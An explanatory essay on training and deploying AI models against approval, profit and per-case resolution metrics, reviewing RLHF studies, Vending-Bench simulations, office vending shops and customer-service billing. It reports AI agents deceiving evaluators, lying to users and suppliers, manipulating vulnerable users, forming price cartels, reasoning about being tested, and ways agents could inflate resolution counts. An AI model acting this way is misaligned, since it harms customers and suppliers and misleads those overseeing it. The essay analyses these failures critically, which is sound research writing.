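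OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong said the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are often a sign of usefulness, but not a reliable one. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use a chatbot more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

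### When raters lack the facts

Approval might also train a model to make its mistakes harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two models of about 7 billion parameters. The first answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from a model that predicted how people would judge such arguments. In a separate run, the reward came from a model of people's general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The second model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

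The researchers then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. They sampled 250 questions for each task. The last two columns below cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
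|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the correctness of the models' answers. Evaluators put about as much effort into judging the answers after training as before, but the invented evidence had become more convincing and the faulty programs more convoluted.

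A later review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), found that the training software had cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. As a result, the model could not have worked out the answers to 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the passages. When the reviewers supplied the full text and used a newer model, training with the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, although the software had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

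Wen's team told the reviewers that they limited the information by design, since real raters can't check long documents either. The original paper doesn't mention this limit and presents the training as standard. Because of the limit, the paper is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which a model can often earn approval by being right.

Another result from Chandna and colleagues may be more relevant to outcomes that nobody can verify. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance while the reward rose. They don't call this reward hacking, because accuracy did not fall. But a customer who bought the model because its reward score rose would have paid for more persuasive guesses.

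### Manipulating only the users who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied ratings from users, whom an assistant can get to know during a conversation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

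In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the error got poor ratings, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to cast doubt on the trip. In another, simulated users talked about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few "gameable" ones rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% were gameable, the assistant learned to recognise and encourage them while advising everyone else properly.

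Suppose sound advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 20% of gameable users, while encouragement pleases 20% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable users. If 2% of users are gameable, an assistant gets 78.8% approval by giving everyone sound advice and 21.4% by encouraging everyone. It gets 80.2% by encouraging only the gameable users and giving everyone else sound advice. An A/B test would show a small improvement over giving everyone sound advice, and a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find only two harmful ones.

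The assistant remained harmful even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and started talking users out of travelling. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

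No real person took part, and the gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues got similar results without telling the model about these traits. The experiment shows that training can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but it does not measure how many real users reward manipulation.

After this training, larger models tended to behave better than smaller ones in some settings and worse in others, according to *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026). The researchers trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on three of these settings, with half the simulated users gameable, and measured how much worse the models treated gameable users than others. This gap tended to shrink with model size in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of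 −0.84) and grow with size when models gave general advice (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72).

Differences between the two settings explained much of the reversal. In the therapy setting, the instructions gave the model the role of a therapist and stated that a user was vulnerable. In the advice setting, the model had to infer the vulnerability from a validation-seeking tone, which larger models did better. When Eshuijs and colleagues gave the advice model a therapist's role, stated the vulnerability and removed the difference in tone, the results came close to those for therapy. Two models without safety training behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models, so size alone had not protected the larger chat models. All 11 models are from 2024 or earlier, and it remains unknown whether the reversal extends to the largest models.

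The available evidence on commercial models concerns finished products, and outsiders can't vary how those products are trained. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o did. One of the psychiatrists told the Times that GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns over long conversations.

### Judging answers in hindsight

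If people approve bad answers because they don't yet know the consequences, developers could ask them later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop. A chatbot knew the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with a higher score the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

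A chatbot trained on immediate ratings from language models playing customers reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' true outcome averaged −0.71. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when none of the televisions did. A chatbot trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome received a lower rating (0.41) but produced a better outcome (0.18).

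Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try chatbots trained in the two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two and slightly favoured the worse one. Based on further tests of models from this research, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on immediate approval systematically made them more indifferent to the truth.

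Hindsight works here because a false claim that raises a customer's expectations doesn't change the television's features. A simulated outcome has the same advantage if the simulator isn't given the chatbot's statements. When the small chatbot's own underlying model simulated the outcomes, it was less accurate, but the true outcome was still positive, at 0.12. However, a simulator that consistently underestimated a risk would train the chatbot to ignore that risk.

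The delay before the rating also has to be long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the delay grows. If each day counts γ times as much as the day before, a rating after N days can miss up to γ^(N+1) of the total weight. With γ = 0.99, that is 73% after a month and 2.5% after a year. A company that updates its assistant every few weeks would have to train on ratings of a version it had already replaced, or rely on a simulation.

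Waiting does not give users expertise they lack. Anyone can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but the shopkeeper would be no better able to judge her tax advice after a year. Waiting also doesn't show people what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In the human study, buyers learned whether their product met their needs, but people who bought nothing learned nothing more. A chatbot could therefore talk a customer out of a good purchase without lowering its hindsight rating. The researchers could calculate what that customer had missed because they had written the product list, but no such list exists for a job someone turned down or a treatment they refused.

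Some people also remain pleased with a sycophantic assistant for a long time. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, and Fortune (2026) reported a revolt, partly over the newer model's colder personality. These users had been able to reconsider for months. Some may have known what suited them, while others may have been worse off without realising it. Asking them again later would not show which were which.

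## Sales and profit as targets for AI agents

A bank balance is harder to misjudge than an answer someone rates with a thumbs-up. But as with the trading agent's $200,000 gain, an exact figure doesn't show whether the agent earned the money honestly. A supplier's discount adds the same amount to the balance whether the agent bargained well or made up a rival offer. The supplier can't see the agent's records. The owner can, but has little reason to read them while the balance is rising.

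### Training a model to sell

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win customers also makes it less truthful. They used two small open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and three tasks: sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The instructions told the models to stay faithful to the source material. For each product, candidate or article, training worked as follows:

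1. The model wrote two versions of the text.
2. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, read both and chose one. Each had a short biography, and one of them was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. In the first method, rejection fine-tuning, training made the majority's choice more probable and discarded the other text. In the second, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people had said about the two texts.

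The trained models then competed against the originals on 1,024 new items per task. A tie would be 50% of the choices. Llama's sales pitches won 56.3% after the first method and 55.9% after the second. Qwen's hardly improved, at 50.1% and 50.5%. In the other two tasks, the gains ranged from 2.4 to 7.5 points.

GPT-4o then looked for harmful content. The table gives the share of texts it flagged.

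| Flagged content | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| "Disinformation" in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
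| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| "Disinformation" in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

El and Zou's abstract reports these changes in relative terms, which makes some of them sound much larger. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. With 1,024 pitches, chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The abstract pairs the 14.0% rise with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the sales gain came from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

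The share of Qwen's posts flagged as disinformation nearly tripled, too large an increase to attribute to chance in the sample of articles. But the share fell for Llama's posts, and "disinformation" here means any number that isn't in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80, which is false but not necessarily deliberate.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again on average. Disinformation in speeches did not, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original version, 18 showed an increase with the first audience and 13 with the second.

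They also asked real people to choose between pairs of Llama's pitches, and 520 of 925 choices (56.2%) favoured the trained model. This is good evidence that training made the pitches more appealing, although the choices came from only 38 participants and 49 pairs. It doesn't show that dishonesty made them more appealing. Even if every additional flagged pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, those pitches would explain only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points that Llama gained in the simulation. Nearly all of the improvement must have come from something else, such as a livelier style or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag.

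The experiment therefore supports the claim that training on what an audience chooses can make false statements more common, even when the instructions forbid them. It doesn't show that a model must become less honest to sell more. The simulated customers also never received the product. In another of El and Zou's examples, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material, and a real customer might return the case if it turned out to be made of something else.

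### A simulated year in business

An owner can also tell an agent to make money without changing its training. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine to test whether they could keep a simple business running for a long time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got sidetracked, and rarely recovered from these mistakes.

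The current version, *Vending-Bench 2* by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, is harder. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and customers may demand refunds. The instructions say the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. In a variant called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

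Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports the balances and what the company found in the agents' emails, notes and reasoning.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
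| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

The most profitable agent was the one that never lied, so dishonesty was not necessary for success. An owner who saw only the agents' balances could not have ranked them by honesty. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports, citing TechCrunch, that Opus 5 made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

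Opus 5.5 ended with a lower balance than Opus 5, but the gap is smaller than the margin of error on Opus 5's balance alone, about $2,100, so it does not show that refusing to collude reduced earnings. A more honest model can also earn less for other reasons. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors, did not tell the lies they had told, and earned much less. But it also made business mistakes that honesty does not explain. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and often left its machine mostly empty.

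Some of the lies were profitable. In one run, Opus 5.5 was buying sodas at $1.35 each. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a price the current supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Applying that test means comparing emails with the agent's own records, which the supplier could not see, and a single run produces 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

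### What the agent believes about the test

Profit is the only goal in the instructions, and an agent might treat the exercise as a game in which bluffing is fair, as in poker. Its behavior would then be a poor guide to how it would treat real suppliers.

Several agents reasoned about whether the people they dealt with were real. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Opus 4.8 turned down one price agreement because it was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs thinks fear of consequences explained such refusals better than ethics did.

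In the latest example, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was being tested and recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and finished 12th.

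An agent that suspects it is being tested can become bolder or more timid, so we can't correct the results by assuming that it would behave better or worse in real use. The simulations still show that several leading models will deceive suppliers to raise a balance without being told to deceive anyone. An agent that mistook a real shop for a test might also treat real customers as part of the simulation.

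### Agreements to keep prices high

An Arena game from July 2026 shows why agents form cartels and why the cartels break down. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

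Suppose the three machines together sell 90 bottles a day and customers always buy the cheapest. At $2.15, each machine sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. An agent that cuts its price by a cent sells all 90 and makes $57.60 a day until the others respond. If they keep undercutting each other, the price falls toward $1.50, where profit is zero. An agent told to maximize profit therefore has reason to propose a price agreement, to break it, and to punish any other agent that breaks it.

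Some agreements held. In one run, Opus 4.8 accepted a rival's proposal, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and threatened a price war against anyone who charged less. In further business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The agents could also appeal to a simulated "management", but it answered every report by saying it might or might not act, and it never intervened. A firm that ignored such reports would teach its agents that nobody enforces the rules.

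Agents may not need to exchange messages to collude on prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on GPT-4 set prices against each other in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They soon reached prices above the competitive level, apparently in part to avoid a price war. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on how high prices went.

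This kind of high price is much harder to police than the vending cartels. Opus 4.8's emails would be useful evidence to a prosecutor, but when agents merely watch each other's prices, there is no agreement to find, and American price-fixing law generally requires one. A shop owner whose pricing agent does this sees only healthy margins. She could test the agent by feeding it a rival's price cut and checking whether it retaliates.

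### Real shops

AI agents running real shops have mostly had the opposite problem of giving too much away. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let employees talk it into discounts. It also made false statements, but these did not increase profit. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and it once promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

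Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which had newer models, better tools and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set revenue targets for Claudius and had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the whole price of an item, whereas a discount gives up only part. An owner who tracked only discounts would have judged Cash very successful. The shop began to make money, but perhaps in spite of Cash. Anthropic gives more credit to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

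Similar things happened at other offices. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with more than $14,000 in total sales, none of which made a meaningful profit. One customer got an agent to add "trust" and "business" scores to every message, and the agent then seemed to prioritize these scores over profit. It agreed to sell another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Agents also invented things, including a pricing team of four named people. Almost all the deception Andon Labs found served to please a customer, as one might expect of models trained on people's approval.

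These shops ran on models from 2025, and their customers worked mostly at AI companies and enjoyed trying to trick them. We can't infer that the models of late 2026 would be as generous. The newest real-world results provide more evidence about profit than about conduct. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent and run their own businesses. In early December 2026, it listed 15 businesses, including a service for printing funeral programmes at short notice. Together they had made 12 sales, and each had lost between $18 and $503. Ruthless behaviour in a simulation is therefore not yet evidence that real businesses profit from ruthless agents.

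### Where complaints and law already help

Real customers and suppliers can do things that simulated ones mostly can't, such as returning a product, disputing a card payment or going to court. How much these options help depends on whether the customers and suppliers can tell when they have lost out.

| Conduct | Who loses | Whether they can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a refund that is due | The customer | Yes, at once |
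| Describing a product falsely | The customer | Often, once it arrives |
| Keeping goods without paying | The supplier | Yes, if it checks shipments against payments |
| Inventing a rival's quote | The supplier | Rarely |
| Fixing prices | All customers | Rarely |

A firm can build some of these corrections into its metric. Suppose an honest pitch brings 100 orders and 5 returns, while a misleading one brings 110 orders and 20 returns. An agent rewarded for orders at checkout learns to mislead. If the firm counts sales only after the return period, the honest pitch earns credit for 95 sales and the misleading one for 90. This delays the reward by a few weeks and works only for claims that customers can check at home before the period ends, so it would not expose a false claim about how long a battery will last.

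The law already forbids much of this conduct. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and El and Zou based their test for misrepresentation on it. But someone has to notice the breach. Claudius and Seymour Cash were both ready to agree a price for onions months in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids it. AI providers can also refuse some uses. OpenAI refused to let El and Zou train GPT-4o-mini on campaign speeches but allowed training on sales and social media posts.

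Complaints and penalties may also change which kind of misconduct an agent chooses. Fable 5 lied to suppliers and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend less on how harmful an act is than on how easily someone could detect it. One model's behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence, but if the speculation is right, stricter handling of refunds and returns would push such an agent toward the practices in the last two rows of the table, where the people who lose money seldom find out.

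## Customer-service cases billed as resolved

Vendors of AI customer-service agents now charge per solved case, even though a customer who got her answer and one who gave up can leave identical transcripts. Each vendor has therefore had to decide whether to count a case as solved when the customer stops replying.

### Why vendors and buyers like paying per case

For decades, companies paid for support software by the seat, meaning a fee for each employee who used it. The number of seats stopped reflecting the work done once software began answering customers itself, as the analyst Craig Durr explains in TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*. A fee per solved case appeals to buyers because they owe nothing when the agent fails and an employee has to take over. The vendor earns more as the agent improves. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) argues that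 pricing must match value if people are to trust AI, and Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* makes a similar point in favour of Zendesk, a rival vendor.

The incentive seems to have worked, at least by the vendor's count. VentureBeat reports that Fin, Intercom's agent, resolved 23% of conversations at its launch in 2023 and 67% by March 2026. By September the company put the figure at 76% (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*). At a fixed price per case, the rise from 23% to 76% more than triples the revenue from the same number of conversations.

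Buyers also have reason to care more about this rate than the price. Durr says that a vendor charging $2.00 and handling 70% of a company's cases beats one charging $0.50 and handling 30%. If employees handle the rest at $6 per case, 10,000 cases cost $32,000 in total with the first vendor and $43,500 with the second. This comparison assumes that the first vendor really solves the 70% of cases it handles.

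Fin costs $0.99 per case. According to Durr, HubSpot has cut its price from $1.00 to $0.50, while Zendesk charges $1.50 for cases bought in advance and $2.00 otherwise. A listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, also gives Zendesk's price as $1.50. Zendesk itself publishes no price for its newest plans and refers buyers to its sales team.

### Two rules for silence

Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help page from Intercom, describes two kinds of resolution that the company charges for. In a confirmed resolution, the customer says that Fin's last answer helped. In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help. When Fin runs on another company's help desk, 24 hours of silence counts as an assumed resolution. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* incorrectly states that Intercom charges only when a customer confirms the resolution.

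According to Intercom's help page, the buyer pays if a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detected the frustration and passed her to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if she later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period. It charges nothing if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that she ignored. Since March 12, 2026, Intercom has also charged $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the buyer designed to end with a handoff to a person. It doesn't charge when Fin hands over a customer it cannot help.

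Zendesk has sorted cases into three tiers since May 18, 2026. If an employee finishes the case, it is an "assisted escalation". If the AI agent answers and the customer doesn't write back for 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent resolved the request. If it judges that the agent did, the case is a "verified resolution", and Zendesk deducts its price from the buyer's allowance. Otherwise, the case is a "contained resolution" and is free. The subscription includes an allowance of $2 to $10 per seat each month, up to $5,000 a year, and buyers can top it up.

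Zendesk's check predates the tiers. Its August 2024 rules already required 72 hours of inactivity and an AI evaluation for chatbot conversations, although some automatic email replies counted on silence alone. The main change in May was to the success rate on the buyer's dashboard, which used to include only verified cases and now includes contained ones too. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) warns that the rate may rise as a result. Durr's remark that Zendesk counts 72 hours of silence as a resolution is therefore fair about the dashboard but not about the bill.

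Neither rule appears to have changed since. Intercom renamed itself Fin and became part of Salesforce on September 10, 2026, but Abbas (2026), writing for a competitor, still reported the $0.99 price and the 24-hour rule in October. Zendesk's help pages still describe the May tiers.

### The bill for 10,000 conversations

Suppose a broadband company has 10,000 conversations in a month. In 3,000 of them, the customer asks for a person and gets one. In 2,000, the AI agent's answer helps and the customer thanks it. In the other 5,000, the customer stops replying after an answer. Of these customers, 3,500 have what they need and 1,500 have given up, so the agent has solved 5,500 cases in total.

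Under Fin's rule, the company pays for 7,000 cases. Under Zendesk's, the number depends on how well the language model distinguishes silent customers who got help from those who gave up. If it counts as resolved all 2,000 cases where the customer said thank you, 90% of those where a silent customer got help and 40% of those where one gave up, the company pays for 5,750 cases. The table ignores subscriptions and included allowances, and its last column separates the effect of Zendesk's rule from that of its price.

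| | Fin's rule at $0.99 | Zendesk's rule at $1.50 | Zendesk's rule at $0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases charged | 7,000 | 5,750 | 5,750 |
| Unsolved cases among them | 1,500 | 600 | 600 |
| Bill | $6,930 | $8,625 | $5,693 |
| Cost per solved case | $1.26 | $1.57 | $1.04 |

Under Zendesk's rule, the buyer pays for fewer than half as many unsolved cases, but with these figures the buyer saves money only if the price is below about $1.20.

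The rules differ more when the agent gets worse. Suppose 1,000 of the silent customers who used to get help now give up. Fin's bill stays at $6,930, while the cost per solved case rises to $1.54. Zendesk's bill falls by $750, though the buyer still pays more per solved case ($1.75). The bill falls only because the language model passes good answers more often than bad ones. The model can detect that an answer addressed the wrong question, but not whether the customer's router came back on, and a more fluent agent may get more bad answers approved.

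Zendesk's dashboard is now a less accurate measure of the success rate than its bill. In the original example, Zendesk's old formula would have reported 57.5%, close to the true 55%, while the new one reports 70% for the same conversations.

Zendesk (2026) promises that a dedicated AI model independently confirms every resolution it charges for. But Zendesk runs both the agent and the checker and bills for the resolutions, so it gains if the checker is lenient. Buyers can also no longer use their own definition of a resolution in its advanced product. Zendesk (2025) announced that it would remove that option by the end of February 2026, arguing that its own measure better shows whether the agent addressed the customer's query. Zendesk does show administrators which tier each conversation received and why, so a buyer who doubts a charge can read the case.

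### How an agent could raise the count without helping

Intercom trains its models partly on resolutions. Fergal Reid, its chief AI officer, said on the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026 that his team had built a model to predict whether an answer resolved the customer's query. Intercom uses that prediction as one of several rewards in reinforcement learning, along with others for things like length and formatting. VentureBeat reports that Fin Apex 1.0, the model Intercom introduced in March, learned from real resolution outcomes. If those included assumed resolutions, training rewarded some answers that made people give up.

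An agent trained or selected this way could raise its count by several routes:

- It could guess instead of asking what the customer means. Under Fin's rule an ignored question earns nothing and an ignored answer earns $0.99.
- It could discourage replies, for instance with a long, confident answer that ends in a goodbye.
- It could make a person harder to reach. Fin has a setting under which it collects details before a transfer. If a customer asks for a person and then falls silent during those questions, Intercom charges for a resolution, although the same help page promises elsewhere that a request for a person is never billable.
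- It could bring conversations to an early end. A phone call counts once Fin has given one answer from the company's help articles and the call is over, so a caller who hangs up in annoyance counts too.
- Under Zendesk's rule, it could write for the model that reads the transcript. "Your refund is on its way" looks like a solution whether or not anyone has issued the refund.

Suppose the broadband company's agent became discouraging enough that 500 of the 3,000 customers who would have asked for a person left without asking. Fin's bill would rise by $495 and Zendesk's by about $300, although the agent would not have solved any more cases. The company's employees would have 500 fewer cases to handle, which would also look like success.

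These behaviours are possible, but none has been documented in either vendor's agent. Some evidence suggests that Intercom considers more than a customer's silence. Fin advertises that its newer model, Apex 2.0, produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented statements) than Apex 1.0, and asks for clarification instead of guessing. According to OpenAI, Intercom's live tests compare customer satisfaction as well as resolution rates. Reid told Anthropic that the company never wanted a "deflection engine" that would frustrate customers.

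Slower answers raise Fin's resolution rate, according to the podcast's notes. Customers may take a reply more seriously when it seems to have taken some thought, or a few may have left before it arrived. Either would raise the rate, so the count can be hard to interpret.

### What one customer complained about

The most detailed complaint comes from an employee of a company that makes photo equipment for museums and theme parks. In the Intercom forum thread *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, bosbeest (2025) objected to paying for conversations in which staff had stepped in to correct Fin. During a server outage, staff replied at once to everyone who wrote, and Intercom charged about $1 each time. To avoid the fee, staff would have had to let stressed customers work through Fin's useless instructions until the customers asked for a person.

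According to bosbeest, Intercom said the rule stops buyers from interrupting after every correct answer to avoid paying. The worry is reasonable, but another customer suggested the less costly remedy of letting staff override Fin for free and investigating accounts that do so unusually often. Intercom's support engineers recommended better help articles, a banner during outages or temporarily switching Fin off, and one of them agreed that stepping in should count as good judgement. Other customers in the thread were happier, including one who said that letting Fin learn from past conversations had raised confirmed resolutions from 15% to almost 30%.

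On May 21, 2025, Intercom announced on stage that it would stop charging buyers when one of their employees replied after Fin. Within two weeks it withdrew the statement, calling it a mistake. Its help page still says the buyer pays if an employee joins after Fin has answered and before the customer has asked for more help.

In a second thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) reviewed four weeks of tickets. Fin had taken part in 40 and marked 16 as resolved, but bosbeest judged that it had not solved nine of those. That leaves seven solved cases, a resolution rate of 17.5% rather than the 40% Fin reported. (The post gives 12.5%, apparently an arithmetic slip.) At the list price for 16 resolutions, each of the seven solved cases cost $2.26. One dissatisfied customer's review of 16 tickets can't show how common such errors are among companies that use Fin. It does show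 that a small buyer can find them by reading every ticket, which the broadband company could not do with 7,000 cases a month.

### Whether bad service comes to light anyway

Vendors can reply that if an agent puts customers off without helping them, those customers will write again, leave poor ratings or go elsewhere, and the buyer will notice and cancel its contract.

Repeat contact is the most useful of these signals. Suppose 40% of the broadband customers who give up will write or call again about the same problem, and 10% of those who get help will return with a new one. The 7,000 cases then produce 1,150 repeat contacts, a rate of 16.4%. If another 500 customers give up instead of getting help, the rate rises to 18.6%, a difference of more than three standard errors. A large buyer could notice that increase, though a company with 16 cases could not, provided the buyer recognises the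 same person across chat, email and telephone and nothing else has changed that month.

The buyer's own records might reveal failed cases that Intercom's refund doesn't cover. The published rule cancels a charge only when the customer returns to the same conversation. If she starts a new conversation, gets another useless answer and gives up again, the buyer pays $1.98 for a problem that nobody has solved. The buyer could track repeat contacts across conversations, but that rate would also fall if the agent convinced customers that there was no point in writing again.

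Satisfaction scores are easier to distort because most people don't answer surveys. Of the 7,000 customers, 79% got help and the rest gave up. If 20% of those who got help respond, all of them satisfied, and 5% of those who gave up respond, all of them dissatisfied, the survey shows 94% satisfaction.

Better evidence exists for some simple requests, such as password resets and order queries, which TechTarget considers the best fit for outcome-based pricing. If a customer logs in ten minutes after resetting her password, the company's records show that the reset worked, whatever she wrote in the chat. A buyer could agree to pay only for cases confirmed by such records, but many questions about bills or policies would not qualify.

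Cancelled contracts are the weakest of the three checks, because the buyer may not mind if people give up. When 1,500 customers give up, the broadband company pays Intercom $1,485 but avoids $9,000 in staff time, at $6 a case. It has little reason to complain until those customers leave, and by then a price rise or a rival's offer could equally explain why they left.

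## Foresight as something to reward

A company's records can show within minutes whether a password reset worked. Foresight takes longer to check, and sometimes nobody can check it. Suppose the owner of the shop that sells running shoes asks an AI agent three questions:

- Will the government raise the tariff on imported shoes before July 1?
- How much would profit rise if the shop opened a store in the city centre?
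- Should the shop spend the next ten years building its own brand?

Anyone can look up the tariff on July 1. The store owner wants advice on the effect of an action, but she will see that year's profit only under the option she chooses, so she can't compare it with the alternative. The ten-year strategy has the same problem, and its result will also depend on hundreds of later choices. People call all three foresight, but only the tariff forecast gets a clear answer. Nearly all the research on training AI to have foresight uses questions of that kind.

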